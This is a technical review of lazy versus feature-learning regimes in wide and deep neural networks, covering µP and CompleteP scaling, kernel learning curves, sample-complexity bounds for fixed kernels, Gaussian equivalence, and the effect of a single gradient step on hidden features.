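| Maximal-update (µP) | √h on the first layer, 1/√h on the output layer | 1/√h | constant | order 1 at any width |

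In µP, the output weights start at size 1/√h and are multiplied by a prefactor of 1/√h, so each hidden unit has an effective output weight of about 1/h, as in the mean-field parameterization. The two parameterizations are equivalent for networks with one hidden layer.

A single gradient step shows why the prefactor and the learning rate have to change together. In the earlier example with NTK scaling, 10,000 weights each moved by 0.01 to raise the output by 1, which takes a learning rate of about 1. In the mean-field parameterization, the slope with respect to each hidden weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the learning rate rises to 10,000, so each weight moves by about 1. The output again changes by 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1. Both networks make the same progress in fitting the data, but only the second changes its hidden features substantially.

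Yang and Hu prove that, for any parameterization in their family, if training is stable and changes the function at all, then at infinite width either the last hidden layer's activations change by order 1 or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes a tanh activation or a smooth version of ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. It uses the weaker definition of feature learning, which requires the features to change but not to improve.

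In the kernel limit, training leaves the last hidden layer essentially as it was at random initialization. This matters most when the purpose of training is to learn features, as in Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word so that similar words get similar vectors. Yang and Hu found that in the NTK limit, the vectors for American cities and states looked random, while infinitely wide µP networks separated the two groups. The µP limit also did better than finite networks on word analogies, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened.

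### Learning rate and loss function

Most practitioners use the standard parameterization, the default in common software, rather than NTK scaling or µP. It has no prefactors, starts the weights of every layer after the first at size about 1/√h, and uses one learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu show that this rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/h to keep the outputs from blowing up, and that the network is then lazy at infinite width. Contrary to what this result suggests, ordinary wide networks learn features in practice, and their best learning rates often fall only as about 1/√h.

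Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, an output that is far too large produces an equally large error signal, which makes the next step even larger. Cross-entropy first converts the outputs to probabilities between 0 and 1, so the error signal stays bounded however large the outputs become. For fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with cross-entropy, they prove that learning rates between 1/h and 1/√h make the outputs diverge with width, while the loss, gradients and hidden activations remain stable. At a rate of 1/√h, the hidden layers learn features at every width.

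They also tested two other explanations. One was that weight updates and activations might be less correlated in practice than the theory assumes, but in transformers this correlation hardly depended on width. The other was that training just above the critical learning rate can recover after the loss rises and the kernel shrinks early on. In a two-layer linear network with the standard parameterization, this recovery still required learning rates of order 1/h. Whether a wide network with standard settings is lazy therefore depends on its loss function as well as its learning rate, and theory based on squared error can be wrong for a classifier.

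The right learning rate also depends on the output scale. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided the output of µP networks by a constant γ, which they varied from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. A small γ gives a large output scale and lazy training. In this regime, the tangent kernel is proportional to 1/γ², so the largest stable learning rate is proportional to γ². Reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 lowers that limit 10,000-fold.

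For large γ, the best learning rate grew as γ^(2/L) in a fully connected network with L layers. If the rate is too small, the hidden activations barely change in the available steps, and the network learns neither lazily nor richly. Even at good learning rates, very rich networks showed a long plateau before the loss dropped. A researcher who varies the output scale at one learning rate can therefore conclude that a regime performs poorly when the network has not yet trained. Atanasov and colleagues also found that vision transformers trained on large image datasets reached the lazy limit when γ was small enough, so the transformer architecture does not by itself prevent lazy training.

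In the proportional limit, a single gradient step can change the features if it is large enough. Penalizing distance from the starting weights, as some fine-tuning methods do, keeps a network closer to its linearization.

### The relative scale of the layers

Two networks with the same initial output can train in different regimes if one of them starts with much larger weights in one layer than in another. The simplest case is f = awx, where the input x and both weights are single numbers. Under gradient flow with equal learning rates, the difference δ = a² − w² stays constant. At x = 1, the tangent kernel is a² + w², which equals √(δ² + 4f²).

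Suppose the target is 1 at x = 1. If a and w both start at 0.1, the output starts at 0.01, δ is 0, and the kernel grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. If a starts at 10 and w at 0.001, the output again starts at 0.01, but δ is almost exactly 100, and the kernel grows by only 0.02%, because when a is this large, a small change in w is enough to reach the target.

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves the training of such a network exactly for inputs of any dimension, with a separate learning rate for each layer. The conserved quantity also depends on these learning rates, so raising one layer's rate can have the same effect as changing its starting weights. The paper finds that in linear networks, features change rapidly only if the layers start in balance. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) also solves the training of two-layer linear networks exactly and finds that relative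 scale controls the transition, although its solutions hold only for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a particular form of initialization.

In nonlinear networks, whether training stays lazy depends partly on which layer starts with larger weights. Kunin and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with a small overall scale to imitate a smaller network. The hidden units turned to line up with those of the target network when the output weights started large and the hidden weights small, but not when the hidden weights started large.

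The difference comes from the activation function. In a linear network, the slope of the output with respect to w is ax, whatever the direction of w. In a ReLU network, the slope also depends on whether the unit is active, which depends on the direction of w. When w is very short, a small movement can change its direction a lot, and so change the inputs on which the unit is active. Large output weights therefore make a linear network lazy but can speed up feature learning in a ReLU network. When the weights are small, a small movement in parameter space is not enough to identify lazy training.

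### Depth and current transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are residual networks. They pass a list of numbers, the residual stream, through a series of blocks, and each block adds its output to the stream:

z_new = z + L^(−p) F(z).

Here F is the block, L is the number of blocks, and the exponent p controls how strongly the network scales down each block as L grows. Values of p from 1/2 to 1 keep the stream stable at large depth. The main candidates are p = 1/2 and p = 1, which multiply each block by 1/√L and 1/L respectively.

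Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that the 1/√L rule makes each block increasingly linear in its own parameters. Their example is a block with two weights, F(z) = w₂w₁z. For the whole stream to change by order 1, each of the L blocks should contribute a change of about 1/L, which requires each weight to move by about L^(p−1). Expanding the product (w₂ + Δw₂)(w₁ + Δw₁) gives two kinds of change:

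- The terms with one weight change, which the linearized block also contains, contribute L^(−p) × L^(p−1) = 1/L.
- The product Δw₂Δw₁, which the linearized block leaves out, contributes L^(−p) × L^(2(p−1)) = L^(p−2).

The nonlinear part is therefore L^(p−1) times the size of the linear part. With the 1/√L rule, this ratio is 1/√L, or 10% for 100 blocks and 1% for 10,000. With the 1/L rule, the two parts stay comparable at any depth. Dey and colleagues confirmed the 1/√L trend numerically in this example, and the same calculation applies to the attention and feed-forward blocks of a transformer. They call the 1/L rule, together with matching rules for the learning rate and other settings, CompleteP.

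A network of lazy blocks is not necessarily lazy as a whole. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) points out that the small linear contributions of many blocks may add up to a change of order 1 in the hidden representation. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) distinguishes a "lazy ODE" regime, in which feature updates inside each block vanish, from one in which they do not. The tangent kernel of the whole network could change substantially while each block stays close to linear in its own parameters, so a single measure of kernel change would miss the laziness of the individual blocks.

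Dey and colleagues measured the effect on compute in language models with about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. They compared a 32-layer model, the best shape for its size, with a narrower 179-layer one. The compute figures show how much more or less computation each rule needed to reach the same loss as µP, which adjusts for width but not for depth.

| Block scaling | Loss, 32 layers | Compute, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers | Compute, 179 layers |
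|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (µP) | 2.302 | baseline | 2.386 | baseline |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 19.6% more | 2.417 | 23.7% more |
| 1/L (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 11.8% less | 2.330 | 34.4% less |

Average accuracy on downstream tasks such as reading comprehension followed a similar pattern. For the 179-layer model, it was 52.0% with µP, 50.1% with the 1/√L rule and 54.3% with CompleteP.

These compute figures reflect more than laziness. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on two-layer models and used it for the deeper ones. In their tests from 2 to 128 layers, the best rate stayed the same only under CompleteP, so the other models may have trained with unsuitable rates. They attribute CompleteP's growing advantage over µP at large depth to this mismatch, and suggest linearization of the blocks as one possible reason that 1/L does better than 1/√L. The compute figures also rest on scaling curves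 fitted to three points. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives the same 1/L rule without requiring that layers avoid laziness, so the rule's success does not show that laziness was the problem.

The theory in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) assigns the 1/√L rule to blocks with one weight matrix and the 1/L rule to blocks with two or more. This agrees with the calculation above, since a block with one matrix has no product of weight changes to lose. In the paper's GPT-2-style transformer, whose blocks contain several matrices, the best learning rate stayed stable across depths under the 1/L rule but shifted under the 1/√L rule.

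The advantage of 1/L also appears with other optimizers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the rule worked for every optimizer it tested. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) finds that, with the Scion family of optimizers, only 1/L gives systematically lower loss as depth increases. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) uses an extended version of CompleteP to set up training runs for 7.2-billion-parameter models.

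Not all the evidence favours 1/L. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), which uses a different optimizer, the best learning rate stayed about the same under every block scaling tested. According to *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*, the evidence on whether 1/√L or 1/L is better is not yet conclusive for networks whose layers start from independent random weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues also consider it unclear which of the two infinite-depth limits is more important to study.

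## What a frozen kernel learns easily and what it learns poorly

A lazy network learns a function that is linear in the parameters but can be highly nonlinear in the inputs. It can learn some nonlinear functions from only a few examples, but others require more examples than any real dataset contains.

### The closest fit in the kernel's norm

Lazy training converges to the perfect fit closest to the starting parameters, and this rule can also be stated in terms of functions. Let the kernel norm ‖g‖_K of a function g be the length of the shortest coefficient vector b for which g(x) = b·φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's gradient at initialization. Among the functions that fit the training data, a lazy network learns the one with the smallest ‖f − f₀‖_K, where f₀ is its initial function. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that if the layers have different learning rates, the squared distance being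 minimized is the sum of each parameter's squared movement divided by its learning rate, so a layer with a higher rate contributes more to the fit.

If the initial output is zero, the squared norm of the final fit is yᵀK⁻¹y. Suppose two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, so K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. Fitting the equal labels (1, 1) gives a squared norm of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Fitting the opposite labels (1, −1) gives 2/0.5 = 4, so the parameters move about 1.7 times as far.

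Opposite labels also take longer to fit. Under gradient flow, the error shrinks as e^(−1.5t) for equal labels and as e^(−0.5t) for opposite ones, so at time 2, 5% of the error remains for equal labels and 37% for opposite ones. The labels (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and training fits the (1, 1) part sooner. At time 2 the predictions are therefore about 0.79 and 0.16. The second prediction started at its correct value of 0, and training has temporarily moved it away.

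Jacot and colleagues give this difference in speed as a reason for early stopping, or ending training before the network fits its data perfectly. In the example, suppose the true values are both 1 but noise has changed the labels to 1.2 and 0.8. The noise lies along the slower eigenvector. At time 2 the predictions are about 1.08 and 0.82, and their average squared distance from the true values is 0.018. Training to a perfect fit raises this error to 0.04. Early stopping helps less when the noise lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, or when much of the true function lies along eigenvectors with small ones.

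The preference for a small kernel norm belongs to lazy training. Full training from small initial weights can favour sparse solutions instead.

### How the error falls with more examples

Large eigenvalues speed up training on a fixed set of examples, and they also reduce the number of examples a network needs to predict well on new inputs. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived a formula for the average test error of kernel regression in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020). They extended it to noisy labels in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). They used approximations from statistical physics, so the formula is not a rigorous theorem for every kernel and dataset.

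The formula uses the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction uᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ keeps its shape when we average it against the kernel: the average of K(x, x′)uᵢ(x′) over random inputs x′ is λᵢuᵢ(x). Write the target as Σ aᵢuᵢ(x), so that aᵢ² measures how much of the target lies along eigenfunction i. Let n be the number of examples, s² the variance of the label noise and r the ridge penalty. The average squared distance between the learned function and the noise-free target is then

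E = [Σ aᵢ² (τ/(τ + nλᵢ))² + s²γ] / (1 − γ),

where

τ = r + Σ τλᵢ/(τ + nλᵢ) and γ = Σ nλᵢ²/(τ + nλᵢ)².

To use the formula, we solve the equation for τ numerically and then compute γ and E. τ acts as an effective penalty. Averaged over training sets, the learned function contains a fraction nλᵢ/(τ + nλᵢ) of the target's i-th component, so that component is mostly learned once n is well above τ/λᵢ. This happens at smaller n for larger eigenvalues, an ordering called spectral bias. The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much the learned function varies between training sets.

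In the simplest case, the kernel has M eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues 1/M, and the target's squared coefficients add up to 1. Without noise or a penalty, the formula gives E = 1 − n/M, so the error falls linearly with the number of examples n and reaches zero at n = M.

When the labels are noisy, more data can increase the error. With noise variance s² = 0.1 and no penalty, the error is 0.6 at n = M/2 but 1.0 at n = 0.9M, no better than always predicting zero. Near n = M, the model can only just fit the noisy labels exactly, and doing so causes large errors on other inputs. Canatar and colleagues show that the best penalty in this case equals the noise variance. A penalty of 0.1 gives errors of about 0.57 and 0.32 at the same two sample sizes, so the error now falls with more data.

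Real kernels have many different eigenvalues. Bordelon and colleagues find that if λᵢ falls as i^(−b) and aᵢ² as i^(−p), the error of a perfect fit to noise-free data falls as n^(−min(p − 1, 2b)). The decay rates b and p, which are properties of the kernel and the target, therefore determine a lazy network's data-scaling exponent. If p = 1.5 and b = 1, for instance, the exponent is 0.5, so four times as much data halves the error.

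Canatar and colleagues also compare tasks by ranking the eigenfunctions by eigenvalue and computing the share of the target that lies along the first one, the first two, and so on. If this cumulative share is higher for one target than for another at every rank, that target has the lower relative error at every sample size, given the same kernel and inputs. On MNIST, a two-layer tangent kernel needed fewer examples to tell 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lay along the leading eigenfunctions.

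### Tests on trained networks

Bordelon and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on polynomial targets of a single degree, using NTK scaling and squared loss. The formula closely matched the test error of a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units on 30-dimensional inputs. It also matched the test error of a four-layer network with only 500 units per layer. The four-layer network began to learn the quadratic target only after about 200 examples, and it did not learn the degree-four target within the range they tested.

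They found similar agreement on 8,000 MNIST images for a network and for its three-layer tangent kernel. They calculated the formula's eigenfunctions and target coefficients from all 8,000 images and labels, including those outside the training set. The test therefore shows that the kernel's spectrum accounts for the network's errors, but it isn't a forecast from the training data alone.

Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a noisy linear target with 25 input dimensions. The network matched the formula up to a certain number of training examples and then stopped matching it, while regression with the infinite-width kernel continued to match. They attribute the mismatch to the network's finite width, which adds errors that depend on its random starting weights.

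### What the architecture puts into the kernel

With independent Gaussian starting weights, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant, meaning it doesn't change when we rotate both inputs together. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel's eigenfunctions are polynomials called spherical harmonics, and all those of the same degree have the same eigenvalue.

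The number of independent spherical harmonics grows quickly with the degree. In 100 dimensions there are 100 of degree one, 5,049 of degree two and 171,600 of degree three. When the dimension d is large, there are about d^k/k! of degree k. The kernel's total strength stays bounded as d grows, so the eigenvalue for each degree-k function has to shrink as about 1/d^k. In the lazy regime, fully connected networks therefore learn low-degree functions more easily, starting with linear functions, then quadratic ones, and so on.

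Depth changes how strong this preference is. For ReLU networks, Canatar and colleagues calculate that the eigenvalues fall more slowly with degree as depth increases, so higher-degree functions add more to the effective penalty while the network learns the lower-degree ones. The architecture can also exclude some functions entirely. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms always computes a linear function plus an even function, so its kernel has a zero eigenvalue for every odd degree above one. Any part of the target with a zero eigenvalue stays unlearned however large the sample, and acts as extra noise.

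Convolutional networks bring a different bias. Geiger and colleagues describe them as fully connected networks with two constraints: many weights are zero, so that each unit responds only to a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share their weights. Consider a network with one convolutional layer that averages its activations over all positions before the output weights. The derivation used earlier for two-layer networks gives the kernel

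K(x, x′) = average of k(x_p, x′_q) over all positions p and q,

where x_p is the patch of image x at position p, x′_q is the patch of image x′ at position q, and k is the tangent kernel of a fully connected network on single patches. If we shift one image and wrap it around at the edges, its patches stay the same and so does the kernel. The learned function therefore gives the same output for an image and its shifted copies.

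The kernel is also local, because the learned function is a sum of functions that each depend on one patch. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 307,720 products of two pixels, counting squares. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels and averaging over positions, at most 45 quadratic features remain. Learning a function from this much smaller set should take fewer examples, if the set contains a good approximation to the target. But this kernel cannot fit a label that depends on where an object is in the image, or on how two distant pixels interact.

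Sharing weights does not by itself give a lazy network shift symmetry. If each position has its own independent random output weight, the terms that compare patches at different positions average to zero in the wide limit. The kernel compares only patches at the same position, so shifting an image changes the result.

### Why a degree-k polynomial takes about d^k examples

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved how much data a rotation-invariant kernel needs to learn polynomials of a given degree when the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If the number of examples n is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension and ℓ is a whole number, kernel ridge regression learns the polynomial part of the target up to degree ℓ and essentially nothing of higher degree. The case ℓ = 1 is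 the earlier result that the fitted function is effectively linear in the inputs for up to about d^1.99 examples.

The lower bound applies to every way of fitting the same kernel, whatever the loss function or penalty. With n examples, the learned function is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xⱼ), one for each training input. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 examples give 10,000 such functions, too few to span the 171,600-dimensional space of cubic spherical harmonics. The bound holds even if we choose the weights with full knowledge of the target.

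The requirement applies even when the target depends on a single direction. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x₁³ − 3x₁, which has almost no linear part in high dimension. A rotation-invariant kernel gives this function the same eigenvalue as the same cubic in any other direction. Until n approaches d³, no rotation-invariant kernel predicts it better than a constant. Since the tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at every depth, adding layers doesn't help while training stays lazy.

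Training the hidden weights can remove this obstacle. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on a one-unit network learns a target of the form σ(w·x) from about d log d examples. A kernel given d^k examples, for any fixed k, still leaves some error unless σ is a polynomial. The comparison favours the network, which has exactly the form of the target, but it still shows that the difficulty comes from the fixed features rather than from the target.

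The remaining error may be small. If the target is a single ReLU unit, the best linear function of the inputs accounts for about 73% of its variance in high dimension, and the best quadratic function for about 97%. A kernel with roughly d^2.5 examples would therefore miss about 3% of the variance. The error is largest for targets with almost no low-degree part, such as x₁³ − 3x₁.

The data requirement is also much smaller than in the classical worst case. Geiger and colleagues note that if we know only that a target cannot change faster than a fixed rate, the test error from n examples in d dimensions may fall as slowly as n^(−1/d). Halving the error then takes 2^d times as much data, or about 10³⁰ times as much in 100 dimensions. By comparison, a cubic target in 100 dimensions takes on the order of a million examples.

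Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that a kernel model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. Between two stages, such as d² and d³, any sufficiently small ridge penalty gives nearly the best error that the kernel allows. The learning-curve formula suggests that this happens because the high-degree eigenfunctions that the model has not yet learned keep the effective penalty τ above zero, even if r is zero. These eigenfunctions let the learned function match the noise at the training points while staying close to a low-degree polynomial elsewhere.

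### When width is the limit

Even with unlimited data, finite width limits what fixed features can express. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that if the number of hidden units is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension, a random features model can fit polynomials only up to degree ℓ. A network linearized in its hidden-layer weights can fit one degree more, because each hidden unit contributes d trainable weights instead of one. In simulations with 30 and 50 input dimensions, the linearized network learned a quadratic target but predicted a cubic one no better than a constant. A two-layer network with about d hidden units can approximate that cubic well if its hidden weights point along the coordinate axes. Ghorbani and colleagues set these weights by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

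For quadratic targets, the same four researchers also compared the linearized model with a network trained by gradient descent. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, studied Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and hidden units that square their input. The target has the form xᵀBx plus a constant, where the matrix B has no negative eigenvalues in the comparison with full training. For N hidden units and N < d, the linearized model leaves the fraction

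(1 − N/d)²(1 − t) + (1 − N/d)t, with t = (trace of B)²/(d‖B‖²),

of the target's variance unexplained. Here ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B.

Suppose the target is x₁² and N = d/2. Then t = 1/d, which is close to zero, and the linearized model leaves about 25% of the variance unexplained. Its random hidden weights cover only half of the space, and they are no more likely to cover x₁ than any other direction. The fully trained network learns the N most important directions of B, and x₁² depends on only one direction, so the network's error goes to zero.

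Once N reaches d, the random weights span the whole space, and both methods fit any quadratic target perfectly. The gap for quadratics therefore comes from limited width, and Ghorbani and colleagues expect it to persist in wider networks only for targets of higher degree. Random features do worse, and when their hidden weights are spread evenly in all directions, they capture no part of a quadratic target whose matrix B has trace zero, even with many more units than dimensions.

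### When structured inputs narrow the gap

Inputs spread evenly over a sphere are a poor model of images. Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, and if they were spread this way, a kernel would need about 300,000 examples to learn quadratic functions of them. The dataset has only 60,000 training images. Yet Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, found that tangent kernels and random features were about as accurate on Fashion-MNIST as a two-layer network, and more accurate than a linear fit.

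They explain this with a model in which both the inputs and the target have low-dimensional structure. The target depends only on d₀ of the d input directions. Along these signal directions each coordinate has variance v, which is at least 1, while every other coordinate has variance 1. For a rotation-invariant kernel, they prove that the number of examples needed depends on an effective dimension,

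d_eff = max(d₀, d/v),

in place of d. A polynomial of degree k in the signal directions then takes on the order of d_eff^k examples.

This formula comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. Stretching the signal directions makes them contribute more to the inner product of two inputs. As long as the other directions still account for most of the total variance, this raises the eigenvalue of a degree-k signal function from about 1/d^k to about (v/d)^k, so the kernel learns it from about (d/v)^k examples. However large v is, the kernel still needs at least about d₀^k examples, because it has to distinguish about that many degree-k functions of the signal directions.

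Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with 1,024 input dimensions, 16 of them signal directions. With v = 1, the effective dimension d_eff is 1,024, and learning a quadratic target takes on the order of a million examples. With v = 8, d_eff is 128 and learning takes about 16,000 examples. With v = 64, d_eff is 16 and the kernel needs only about 256 examples, as it would if the input contained only the signal directions. When they plotted test error against log n divided by log d_eff, the curves for different values of v nearly coincided.

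In the same simulations, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units had substantially lower test error than its tangent kernel, and the gap was largest when v was small. The theory shows that a network of a given width can approximate these targets equally well at any v. But the trained network's test error still rose as v fell, although more slowly than the kernel's. Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain this rise.

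One experiment tested the idea on images by changing the structure of the data in two ways. Natural images vary mostly in their low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark), and their labels also depend mainly on these. The first change added noise to the high frequencies of the Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets, which spread the variance more evenly over all directions. The kernels and random features lost accuracy quickly, while the two-layer network lost much less.

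The next experiment replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs kept their strong directions, but those directions no longer carried information about the label. The tangent kernels again lost accuracy much faster than the trained networks, for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Low-dimensional inputs therefore help a frozen kernel only if the directions with the most variance also determine the label.

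## One gradient step on the features

When the inputs vary equally in all directions and the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension, a frozen kernel can learn only linear functions of the input. A single gradient step on the hidden weights is the smallest change that might lift this limit, and whether it does depends mainly on the size of the step. In this section, "linear" means linear in the inputs unless otherwise noted.

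### Why nonlinear features act like noisy linear ones

In the proportional limit, the input dimension d, the number of examples n and the width N grow together at fixed ratios. A network with 1,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 4,000 training examples is a finite example. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and a hidden unit's weight vector w has length 1, so that z = w·x is a standard normal variable. We can then split the activation function into three parts:

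σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + r(z).

Here μ₀ is the average of σ(z) and μ₁ is the average of zσ(z). The remainder r(z) is uncorrelated with z and has mean zero and variance μ₂². For a ReLU, μ₀ is about 0.40, μ₁ is 1/2 and μ₂² is about 0.091.

Gaussian equivalence is the result that training and test errors stay the same, in the limit, if we replace each feature σ(wᵢ·x) with

μ₀ + μ₁wᵢ·x + μ₂ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is independent Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every unit and every input. The new feature is a noisy linear function of x.

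The remainder is a fixed function of the input, but in high dimensions it is almost useless for prediction. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d. If the target depends on a single direction β, the linear part of each hidden unit has a correlation of about 1/√d with the linear part of the target. The quadratic parts have a correlation of about the square of this, 1/d. Over all N units, the squared correlations add up to about N/d for the linear part and N/d² for the quadratic part. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 units, these sums are about 2 and 0.002, so the random features contain ample information about the linear part of the target and almost none about the rest.

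Researchers relied on this equivalence before anyone had proved it for general loss functions. An appendix to *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) gives a version for fixed weights, in which the network's output and the input's projection β·x onto the target direction become jointly Gaussian. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, extended it to trained output weights, for a broad class of convex losses with a strongly convex penalty. They replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time. Each replacement changes the minimum training loss so little that the total change over all n examples vanishes in the limit.

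Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, Gaussian hidden weights and a smooth, odd activation function, which excludes the ReLU. But in a simulation with ReLU features, 200 input dimensions and 600 examples, the errors of the two models were already very close. Hu and Lu found similar agreement for a classifier with tanh features and logistic loss.

### The linear floor

Independent noise cannot help predict the target, so the Gaussian model can learn only the target's constant and linear parts. Its test error cannot fall below the mean squared error of the best linear approximation to the target.

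Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, combined earlier results to show that this floor applies to ridge regression on a network's random features, on the tangent kernel of its initial hidden weights, and on smooth rotation-invariant kernels. It applies in the proportional limit for any ridge penalty.

Suppose the target is ReLU(z), where z = β·x and β has length 1. Its average square is 1/2 and its mean is 1/√(2π), so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The best linear approximation, 1/√(2π) + z/2, accounts for 1/4 of this. The floor is therefore

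1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091,

which is about 27% of the variance. Increasing the ratio n/d brings the error closer to 0.091, but no fixed ratio brings it lower. The floor is smaller for targets that are closer to linear. For the S-shaped error function erf(z) it is about 0.040, or 9% of the variance.

The tangent kernel shows how a network can fit its training data perfectly and still be stuck at the floor. For two inputs, the hidden-layer part of this kernel is their inner product divided by d, times the average of σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x′) over the hidden units. Two different random inputs are nearly orthogonal, so this average is close to the square of the mean slope, which is 1/4 for a ReLU. For an input paired with itself, it is the mean squared slope, which is 1/2. The kernel table is therefore approximately

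¼ XXᵀ/d + ¼ I,

where X is the table of training inputs. The first term is the kernel of a linear model, and the second has the same form as a ridge penalty. Regression with this kernel predicts new inputs like penalized linear regression, even when the kernel regression itself has no penalty. The diagonal term lets it fit each training label exactly without affecting predictions elsewhere.

### With more data, the floor drops and the equivalence can fail

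*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies untrained random features when n and N are both proportional to d² instead of d. The sum N/d² is then no longer small, so the features carry information about the quadratic part of the target. Parts of degree three and above still act as noise, so the floor on squared error drops to the average square of those parts. For the target ReLU(z), the quadratic part has variance 1/(4π), about 0.080, so the floor falls from 0.091 to 0.011.

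At this scale, the Gaussian model replaces the quadratic features with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. Wen and colleagues show that this replacement can give the wrong classification error when the target depends on only a few directions of the input. If the target depends on u·x, the fitted predictor contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1. This term is skewed and depends entirely on u·x, whereas its Gaussian replacement is symmetric and independent of u·x. The difference does not affect squared error, which depends only on means and covariances, but it can change a classifier's error rate, which depends on the whole distribution.

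The Gaussian model was tested against results for ReLU features with 50 input dimensions and 1,250 examples. One target was a polynomial in a single direction, and the other was a random polynomial in all directions with equally strong parts of each degree. The Gaussian model makes the same predictions for both. Training used either squared loss or hinge loss, a common classification loss, and testing used either squared error or the share of misclassified examples. For the random polynomial, the model's predictions were correct for all four combinations of training loss and test measure. For the single-direction target, they were correct only when both training and testing used squared error.

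Their correction keeps u·x and (u·x)² − 1 as functions of the input and replaces only the rest with Gaussian variables. The proof assumes a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows. The corrected model also predicts when random features can fit every training label in a classification task, which the purely Gaussian model predicts incorrectly.

The failure makes estimates of classification error based on Gaussian equivalence unreliable once n and N reach the order of d². The linear floor is unaffected because it concerns squared error with n proportional to d.

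### What the first gradient step contains

Ba and colleagues ask whether training the hidden weights for one step can get past the linear floor without more data. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x).

The hidden weight vectors start with length about 1 and the output weights aᵢ with size about 1/√N, so each unit's effective output weight is about 1/N, as in the mean-field parameterization. The labels are a single-index target g(β·x) plus noise. Both σ and g have mean zero and a nonzero linear part.

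Training starts with one gradient step on the hidden weights, using n examples and holding the output weights fixed. Ridge regression on n fresh examples then replaces the output weights with new ones. The final predictor is linear in these new weights, but its features depend on the labels of the first n examples.

The step moves each hidden weight vector by

Δwᵢ = ηaᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ,

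where η is the learning rate. The initial outputs f(xⱼ) are close to zero. For Gaussian inputs, the average of σ′ equals μ₁, and the deviations from this average largely cancel in the sum. What remains is

Δwᵢ ≈ ημ₁aᵢv, with v = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

Every unit therefore moves along the same vector v, and the size and sign of its step depend on its output weight. The gradient matrix is nearly rank one. Ba and colleagues prove that the relative error of this rank-one approximation shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

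The vector v is an estimate of the target's linear part. With unlimited data it would equal g₁β, where g₁ is the average of zg(z). With n examples, its squared length is about

g₁² + (average of y²) · d/n,

and the second term is sampling noise. For a ReLU target shifted to have mean zero, with n = 4d and no label noise, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.085. About 75% of the squared length of v therefore lies along β, compared with a fraction of about 1/d for a random vector. A target such as z² − 1 has g₁ = 0, so v would consist only of noise. The analysis excludes such targets.

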